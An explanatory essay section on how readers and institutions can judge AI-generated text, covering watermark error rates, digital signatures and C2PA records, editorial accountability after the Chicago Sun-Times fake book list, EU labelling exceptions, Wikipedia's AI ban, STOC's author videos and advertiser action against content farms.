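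Few readers of AI-generated text can check it for a watermark. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, quotes Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of methods in 2022, as "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or report ones that aren't there. That worry is reasonable, since teachers and employers might treat the result as proof. But a watermark that only approved organisations can read doesn't directly help someone who wonders whether an article in the local paper was AI-generated.

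Even public detectors would be awkward to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model and mark its output with their own keys. A reader who finds a suspicious post would have to try all hundred detectors, and each one adds a chance of a false positive. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent, at least one would flag a human-written text 63% of the time. To bring that down to 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, and texts would have to be about two and a half times as long to give an equally clear result. A shared service could check every key for the reader, but it would need the same low false positive rate for each key.

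### What a mark misses and what it means

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that in the company's tests, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. The EU's code of practice calls for watermarks starting at 200 tokens, so even under good conditions the detector would miss about a fifth of the shortest texts the code covers.

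Rewriting weakens any mark of this kind because the mark depends on the exact words, not their meaning. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Much of that editing won't be meant to remove the mark, as when a reporter reworks a model's draft and may weaken the mark unintentionally. The Next Web (2026) concludes that the mark catches honest users but misses people who deliberately evade it, and adds that Anthropic had published no error rates for its version by mid-August.

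Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The software that picks the words also adds the watermark, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that a rule requiring watermarks on these models would be hard to enforce and that people will still need other kinds of detectors.

For these reasons, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The formula for missing labels applies here too. If 35% of texts are AI-generated and software finds a mark in half of them, an unmarked text has a 79% chance of being human-written, compared with 65% before the check. If 80% of texts were AI-generated, an unmarked text would have only a 33% chance.

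A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words in a text, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from. Anthropic explains that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word in them. If a woman writes to the council in Portuguese about her flooded flat and has Claude translate the letter, the translation will be marked even though everything in it is her own testimony. CEPA, a policy institute, worries about employers, publishers and recruiters who treat a mark as proof of cheating.

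In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the burden of marking will fall most heavily on people who use AI properly. That burden is probably small while so few organisations can check for marks, but it would grow if detectors became public and readers took a mark to mean that a text was worthless. According to a Brookings guide, even a false positive rate of 1% is unlikely to be good enough in education. At that rate, a school that checked 5,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 50.

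Watermarks are better suited to measuring large collections. An agency that received 100,000 comments could estimate how many contain text from a participating company's models, and could correct for errors with more confidence than with an ordinary detector. The agency would still not know how many people sent the comments.

### How digital signatures work

A newspaper that wants readers to be able to confirm its articles can use a digital signature, which works like this:

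1. The newspaper creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone.
2. Software turns the article into a short string of characters, known as a hash. Changing a single comma in the article produces a different hash.
3. The newspaper uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash.
4. A reader's software computes the hash of the copy it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

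If the signature matches, the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The reader also has to know that the key belongs to the newspaper, so a trusted organisation issues a certificate that links the two. If someone steals the private key, they can sign in the newspaper's name until the newspaper cancels the certificate.

The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Its *Content Credentials* describes a signed record that makes tampering evident, along with a model of whom to trust that readers can use to assess it. The record can also include how the file was made. Camera makers and photo-editing software already use the standard for images, and Anthropic attaches C2PA records to supported files that Claude creates or processes. An AI company can use a signature to disclose that AI was involved, and a newspaper can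 use one to vouch for its work.

Signed records can include a trusted time-stamp, which C2PA's guidance describes as proof that something existed at a given time. For example, if a ministry signs a forecast in March and quietly changes it in June, anyone who kept the March copy can show the original version.

Signatures could also reduce the liar's dividend. In the earlier bribe example, if a camera's signature convinced people that a forgery was 1% likely rather than 30%, their belief in guilt could rise from 59% to 98%. But people who leak a document often can't get it signed, or are afraid to sign it themselves. Once the public expects signatures, a politician could dismiss a genuine leak because it is unsigned.

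### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows where a text came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. If the retired engineer had signed his letter to the paper, it would still have given the wrong date for the town bridge, which dates from 1913. If *Suncoast News* had signed its AI-generated report of the board meeting, readers would have received the altered quotations exactly as the paper published them.

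A signature does not prove that a person wrote the text. An editor can paste in a model's text and sign it, and software can sign 500 articles a day for a content farm. The farm's signature would still have some use, since articles signed with the same key come from the same operator, even if their bylines differ. Readers and search engines could then judge that operator by its record. They would have reason to be wary of new keys, though, because an operator with a bad record could start again under a new one.

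### Why copied text loses its record

A photograph is usually shared as a file, which can contain the signed record unless a website strips it out. But when someone copies two paragraphs from a news site into a message, the record stored in the page's code isn't copied with them. C2PA's guidance gives text as an example of a format with no place for an embedded record, and suggests storing the record elsewhere, which works as long as a reader's software can find it.

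*Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the description of a software library, lists three methods from version 2.4 of the standard for attaching a record to text: putting it in a web page's code, adding it as a block of comments in a structured file, or encoding it in characters that readers can't see. These characters can survive copying and pasting.

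*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains the invisible method to the committee responsible for Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode has 256 "variation selectors", which normally adjust the appearance of the character before them and have no visible form themselves. A byte of data also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the record can become one invisible character. A 5,000-byte record would add 5,000 characters, about as many as an 800-word article contains. Programs that count characters, search text or clean up unusual symbols may mishandle these extra characters.

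Even a record that survives copying may not help much in verifying a quotation. The signature covers the whole article, so a single paragraph produces a different hash and fails the check even if its wording is unchanged. A publisher could sign each paragraph separately, but then someone could combine genuine paragraphs in a misleading order. Often the simplest way to check a quotation is to follow a link to the signed original and compare the two.

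Support for text is therefore at an early stage. Constable and Hadley wrote in January 2026 that they had only recently learned of the scheme, and they made no recommendation about it. Anthropic and OpenAI use C2PA for images but rely on watermarks for the text their chatbots write. A signature adds less to an article on a newspaper's own website, because the web's ordinary security already confirms which site a page came from. It would help most with copies, archives and official documents that pass through many hands.

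### Which strategy lasts as models improve

Watermarks will stay useful longer than detectors that rely on wording, because those detectors depend on differences between human and machine writing, which may shrink, whereas a watermark works even if a model writes exactly like a person. But Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to vary less in their choice of next word, which leaves less room for a watermark. The improvement of open-weight models is a bigger threat. Propagandists who used them to avoid watermarks once had to accept noticeably worse prose, but for a routine news article the difference in quality is now close to nothing.

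Marking will probably remain useful for measuring AI-generated text from people who have no reason to hide it. It is a poor defence against anyone determined to deceive, and better models are unlikely to change that.

A model that writes a perfect imitation of a ministry's press release still can't produce the ministry's digital signature without its private key. Better models could help attackers steal keys or find weaknesses in the mathematics, so publishers will have to protect their keys and replace signature methods that fail. This is hard, but publishers can do it without the cooperation of every AI company. Signatures will also be as good evidence of a text's source when 90% of new text is AI-generated as they are today.

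### Who loses if readers distrust unsigned text

If signatures became common, readers might begin to ignore unsigned posts. Suppose 1,000 people post accounts of a flood. Forty work for news outlets that sign their reports, and 900 of the other 960 are telling the truth. A reader who ignores unsigned posts avoids 60 false accounts but also misses 900 true ones, perhaps including the only one from a street that is flooding.

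Large publishers can easily manage keys and certificates, but a volunteer who runs a village newsletter may not know how. Dissidents may be unable to use a certificate that reveals their name, or may live under a government that controls who gets a certificate. Personhood credentials could let them show that they are real people without revealing who they are, but wouldn't show that they saw what they describe.

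Search engines and platforms could make this worse by ranking signed text higher, which would favour established publishers whatever the quality of their work. It would be fairer to use signatures only to check a text's source. Once the health ministry signs everything it publishes, a missing signature is a good reason to doubt a post that claims to come from the ministry. It is almost no reason to doubt a post that claims to come from a nurse at the local hospital, since hardly any nurses sign their posts.

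A newspaper can also sign stories for people who have no signature of their own. It can check the nurse's account and publish it under the newspaper's key without naming the nurse. If the town has lost its newspaper, the nurse may have nobody to take the story to.

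## Editorial accountability

If a newspaper does publish the nurse's account, the hospital can complain to the editor, ask for a correction and in some cases sue. This is editorial accountability, which courts and newspapers relied on long before AI. It means that a named person or organisation answers for a published text, whether a nurse, a reporter or a language model wrote it.

### Why a publisher bothers to check

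Accountability works if the publisher has something to lose, such as its reputation or a lawsuit, and if people who spot a mistake can reach someone who will correct it. Suppose an editor can remove the errors from an article by spending *k* on checking it. Let *e* be the probability that the unchecked article contains an error, *d* the probability that somebody notices the error and traces it to the publisher, and *L* what the publisher then loses. Checking pays if

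*k* < *e* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose a check costs $50, one error in 20 is exposed, and *e* is 41%, the share of AI-generated newspaper articles in which Russell and colleagues found a false or invented claim. Checking then pays if an exposed error costs the publisher more than about $2,400, which a newspaper would lose if a dozen subscribers paying $200 a year cancelled.

Editorial accountability doesn't require anyone outside the newsroom to detect AI. The editor usually knows how an article was written, and has more reason to check AI-generated articles because they contain more errors. At the 5% error rate of human-written articles, an exposed error would have to cost $20,000 to justify the same check. Text that mixes human and AI writing is hard to label, but this isn't a problem here because the publisher is responsible for all of it.

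Publishers have less incentive to check when *d*, the chance that an error comes to light, is low. If only one error in 100 comes to light, the loss has to exceed $12,000 before checking pays. In a town with one newspaper, few errors may come to light, and readers who do hear of one have no rival paper to switch to. Providing an address for complaints and regularly printing corrections make errors more likely to come to light but also more embarrassing for the publisher, which may be why some publishers neglect these practices.

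Accountability fails against disposable sites because *L*, the operator's potential loss, is tiny. A NewsGuard analyst set up an automated news site for $100. If an operator can abandon a site and replace it at that price, the expected loss from leaving an article unchecked is about $2, plus any income lost while the new site has few visitors. Complaints go to journalists who don't exist. Operators who take over a dead blogger's web address or buy a struggling magazine are using up a reputation somebody else built, so they have little reason to protect it.

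### The summer books that didn't exist

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a 64-page summer supplement with a list of recommended books attributed to real authors. More than half of the books did not exist, according to Fortune (2025). The first was "Tidewater Dreams", supposedly by Isabel Allende. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI and had not checked its output.

Buscaglia was working for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content (Fox 32 Chicago, *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*), but evidently nobody there looked up the books. Nobody at the *Sun-Times*' owner, Chicago Public Media, reviewed the supplement either. An executive said the company had never reviewed such inserts, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher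 (interview quoted in Willison, 2025). The *Sun-Times* was also short of staff because a fifth of its employees had accepted buyouts two months earlier. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed the list too.

Readers found the mistake without an AI detector. Futurism reports that a book podcaster posted the page on Instagram and the novelist Rachael King shared it on Bluesky. Buscaglia then admitted to 404 Media that AI had generated the list (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). According to Connecticut Public (2025), by 20 May, two days after the date on the list, the *Sun-Times* had told NPR that its newsroom had not created or approved the section but that the inaccuracy was unacceptable. The paper promised that this would never happen again, and King Features fired Buscaglia.

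So people noticed the errors quickly and knew whom to ask about them. But these errors were unusually easy to catch, because thousands of readers know what Isabel Allende has written. A wrong figure for Medicaid enrolment might have gone unnoticed for years.

The case also shows how companies can shift responsibility to one another. Each one relied on the one before it, and the ban on AI failed because no one checked whether writers followed it. Afterwards, the newspaper could blame its supplier, and the supplier could blame its freelancer. If a newspaper can pass on the blame, it loses less from an error and has less reason to check the next insert. It would have more reason to check if readers held it responsible for everything it distributes under its name.

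### The editorial exception in EU law

European law lets publishers leave the label off AI-generated text if they review the text and take editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission sets a fairly high standard for both conditions in its guidelines.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. Grammar correction, a quick approval, a review by another AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applies is not enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

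Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The Commission says their identity and contact details should be easy to find, which gives readers a way to complain. Under these rules, a civil protection agency can publish an AI-generated safety warning without a label if an official approves it first. Someone who self-publishes their AI-generated book about climate change has to label it if nobody competent has reviewed it.

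There is a good case for this exception. Altay and Gilardi found that readers tend to assume nobody supervised the AI behind a labelled text, so a bare "AI-generated" label would mislead them about an article an editor has checked. The exception also gives publishers an incentive to check facts, which helps readers more than an icon does. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, asked the Commission to consider that media companies already work under strict editorial standards and human responsibility.

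In *AI-generated journalism*, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) object that a broad exception for text under editorial control would leave hardly anything to label, because media companies exercise some control over nearly everything they publish. They argue that readers have a right to know who wrote an article even if an editor has checked every fact in it, because some people trust human journalists more and others may trust AI more. The Dutch readers they surveyed wanted to know an article's source whether or not its subject was controversial, but the experiment had only 227 participants and used two headlines. The Commission has since decided against this view, and its guidelines exempt an AI-generated summary that an editor-in-chief has properly reviewed.

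A more practical problem is that an editor can approve articles without checking them. An editor who spends 20 minutes checking each article can get through 24 in an eight-hour day. A site that publishes 500 articles a day would need 21 editors, and an authority could ask who they are. But a local paper's only editor could check 20 AI-generated articles a day or approve them all unchecked, and the articles would look the same.

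Written records would help an authority tell the difference. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice would have had publishers document their review procedures, the date of each approval and the final version of the text. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists, in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), called this an unacceptable burden that could lead to indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. They wanted the law to presume that outlets with legal responsibility for their content also exercise editorial control. The final code comes close to this because it lets media companies rely on their existing procedures and professional standards, as Munch reports.

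That protects press freedom, but it leaves authorities with little to inspect. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that it is also unclear how much oversight is enough. An authority could still judge a publisher by its results. If an outlet's reports of public meetings regularly contain quotations that don't match the recordings, it is hard to believe anyone checked the facts.

### Newsroom rules, press councils and disclosure laws

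Most American newspapers have no public rules on AI, and those that do differ widely. In the sample of 200 that Russell and colleagues examined, one policy requires journalists to verify AI-generated content and to tell readers about AI assistance and its limitations. A student newspaper bans generative AI and warns that editors can fire anyone who uses it. Two papers in the sample had bans, and each was included because a detector had flagged one of its articles. The flags may have been mistakes, or guest writers may have used AI, but like the King Features case, they suggest that a ban has little effect unless someone enforces it.

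Journalists can also agree on national rules. In May 2025 the Greek journalists' unions adopted a ten-point code of ethics for AI that includes editorial responsibility and transparency, according to the European Federation of Journalists. Many European countries also have a press council, which hears complaints about news outlets and can usually ask an outlet to publish the council's ruling. A misquoted resident can complain to the council if the editor won't listen.

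| Rule | Who enforces it | Penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom policy | Editors | Staff can lose their jobs | Readers can't see whether anyone follows it |
| Press council | A body outside the newsroom, after a complaint | Usually a published ruling | Outlets can often refuse to take part |
| EU labelling duty with the editorial exception | Mainly national authorities | Fines | Nominal review is hard to prove |
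| Proposed duty to label unless a journalist has transformed the text | Public authorities | Fines, if it followed the EU model | Nobody has defined how much rewriting is enough |

Piasecki and colleagues propose the rule in the last row, which would require a label on any AI-generated news text about public affairs unless a journalist has done more than paraphrase it. This rule would give readers more information about authorship, but it could reward rewriting over fact-checking. An article that a reporter thoroughly rewrote would not need a label even if it still contained an invented quotation, while one that an editor fully fact-checked and left unchanged would need one.

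Newsroom policies and press councils work best for outlets that already care about their reputation. A content farm won't join a press council, so only the law or a company that the farm depends on can pressure it.

### Wikipedia's stricter approach

Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief, and many of its editors use pseudonyms. It relies instead on citations that readers can check, a public record of every edit, and volunteers who undo bad ones. AI strains this system because a contributor can generate a page far faster than volunteers can check its sources.

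English-language Wikipedia has tightened its rules on generative AI in stages. Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new editors, describes the 2025 rules in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Editors could not use generative AI to create images or take part in discussions, and under a new guideline they were not supposed to generate whole articles with language models. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors saw this guideline as a placeholder. It did not prohibit adding AI-generated paragraphs to an existing article.

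On 20 March 2026 the editors closed that gap by prohibiting the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that reports about AI problems had been overwhelming them. People can still have a model suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They can also use AI for translation. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German-language edition had already adopted a broader ban, with support from almost two-thirds of voters.

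There is little evidence on whether Wikipedia's 2026 rule has reduced errors or saved volunteers time. It could save time if volunteers can remove AI-generated text without first refuting each claim. But they have to recognise the text, so the rule depends on detection in a way that a newspaper's responsibility for its articles does not. In 2025, Wiki Education's staff noticed AI text by signs such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places, which a contributor can easily remove. They also checked whether new editors' citations were real, which takes longer but catches invented sources no matter who wrote the text. Researchers could test the ban by counting invented citations in samples of new text from before and after March 2026, and in language editions with different rules.

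### A conference that makes authors explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing ways to hold individual authors accountable. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the work. The programme committee expected a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

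The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) allows authors to use AI in papers for its 2027 conference, but its *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and fully responsible for the submission, and to disclose any substantive use of AI. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, whereas reviewers at many conferences don't know who wrote a paper. Nobody can submit more than five papers. For each paper, an author must also appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the main ideas. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by 16 November 2026 counted as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

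The video requirement means that submitting a paper takes effort again. A model can write the paper and the slides, but the author still has to spend time preparing and show some understanding. The requirement may be unfair to people who are good at proofs but bad at speaking, or who are not fluent in English. Showing reviewers the authors' names may also favor famous researchers.

STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. In early November 2026, its public list of submissions for 2027 contained 1,665 papers. The committee has 99 members, so that is about 17 papers per member, compared with eight if there had been 800. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new policies.

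Submissions to STOC more than doubled despite the rules, but this increase doesn't show whether the rules work, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. Submissions rose by 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences and tripled at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The two theory conferences are a poor guide to what STOC would have received without the rules, because their deadlines were earlier and AI may have become better at proofs before STOC's deadline.

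The list also dates from before the video deadline, so it includes any papers whose authors later failed to send a video. The limit of five papers per person was unlikely to cap the total, since it affects only people who would have submitted more. As few as 333 people with five papers each could have filled the whole list.

The rules were also meant to improve the papers and talks, and a count of submissions doesn't measure their quality. Better evidence would include how many authors sent no video, how often speakers turned out not to understand the proof they were presenting, and how many accepted papers turn out to be wrong. Authors will learn the committee's decisions on 1 February 2027. Even with this evidence, it would be hard to separate the effects of the rules, because STOC introduced them all at once. The committee calls them experiments and plans to adjust them for later conferences.

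### Who can enforce accountability on millions of pages?

An anonymous site has no reputation to protect, but it needs visitors and income. Search engines, recommendation feeds and advertisers can take those away without a court order, which gives them more power over such a site than any press council has.

In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other companies appeared with the story. NewsGuard (2026), which describes the case, sells a list of content farms that advertisers can use to exclude those sites before their software bids for space. The list makes accountability easier to enforce, since an advertiser can avoid thousands of sites without examining any of them.

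NewsGuard gave no figures on how much income the sites lose because of the list. Ad requests from AI slop pages more than quadrupled between January and September 2026, although NewsGuard launched the list in March. This increase doesn't prove that the list failed, because requests only offer ad space for sale and can rise even while more advertisers refuse to buy.

But a partial boycott probably won't be enough. A slideshow page that costs $2.25 to make can break even with five visitors who see every ad. If advertisers' refusals cut the income per ad by 80%, the page needs 25. That would hurt a site with few visitors, but not one whose stories Google Discover recommends to thousands of people.

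Search engines and feeds can do more because they control how many visitors they send to a site. Google's record is mixed. Its products avoided promoting the fake local news sites that ChatGPT cited in NPR's test, though this doesn't show what happened to the sites' audiences. But its Discover feed recommended many of the French content farms.

Penalties would last longer if they applied to operators instead of single sites. Operators often run dozens of sites and can register a new web address in minutes, but they need an account to receive advertising money. If an advertising network closed that account, the operator would lose the income from all the sites connected to it.

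These companies may treat age and fame as signs of accountability because they are easy to measure. Suppose 1,000 news sites open in a year, 950 of them content farms and 50 honest start-ups. A search engine that demotes every new site will be right 95% of the time, but it will also hide all 50 start-ups, perhaps including the only one that covers a town without a newspaper. The *Sun-Times* would also have passed a test of age or fame when it distributed a reading list that included invented books.

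Ratings can also be wrong, and a site that loses its advertising over one company's judgement may not know why. NewsGuard's published criteria for content farms don't mention a site's age or size, which is fairer to newcomers. But NewsGuard has a commercial interest in finding more farms, and its ratings of established outlets are disputed. Any company whose ratings determine a site's income should explain a bad rating to the site and let it appeal.

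Raters could also test accountability directly by reporting a real mistake to a site and checking whether anyone corrects the article. A reply alone would not be enough, because a content farm could have a chatbot send one. A volunteer who runs a village newsletter could pass the test as easily as a national newspaper.
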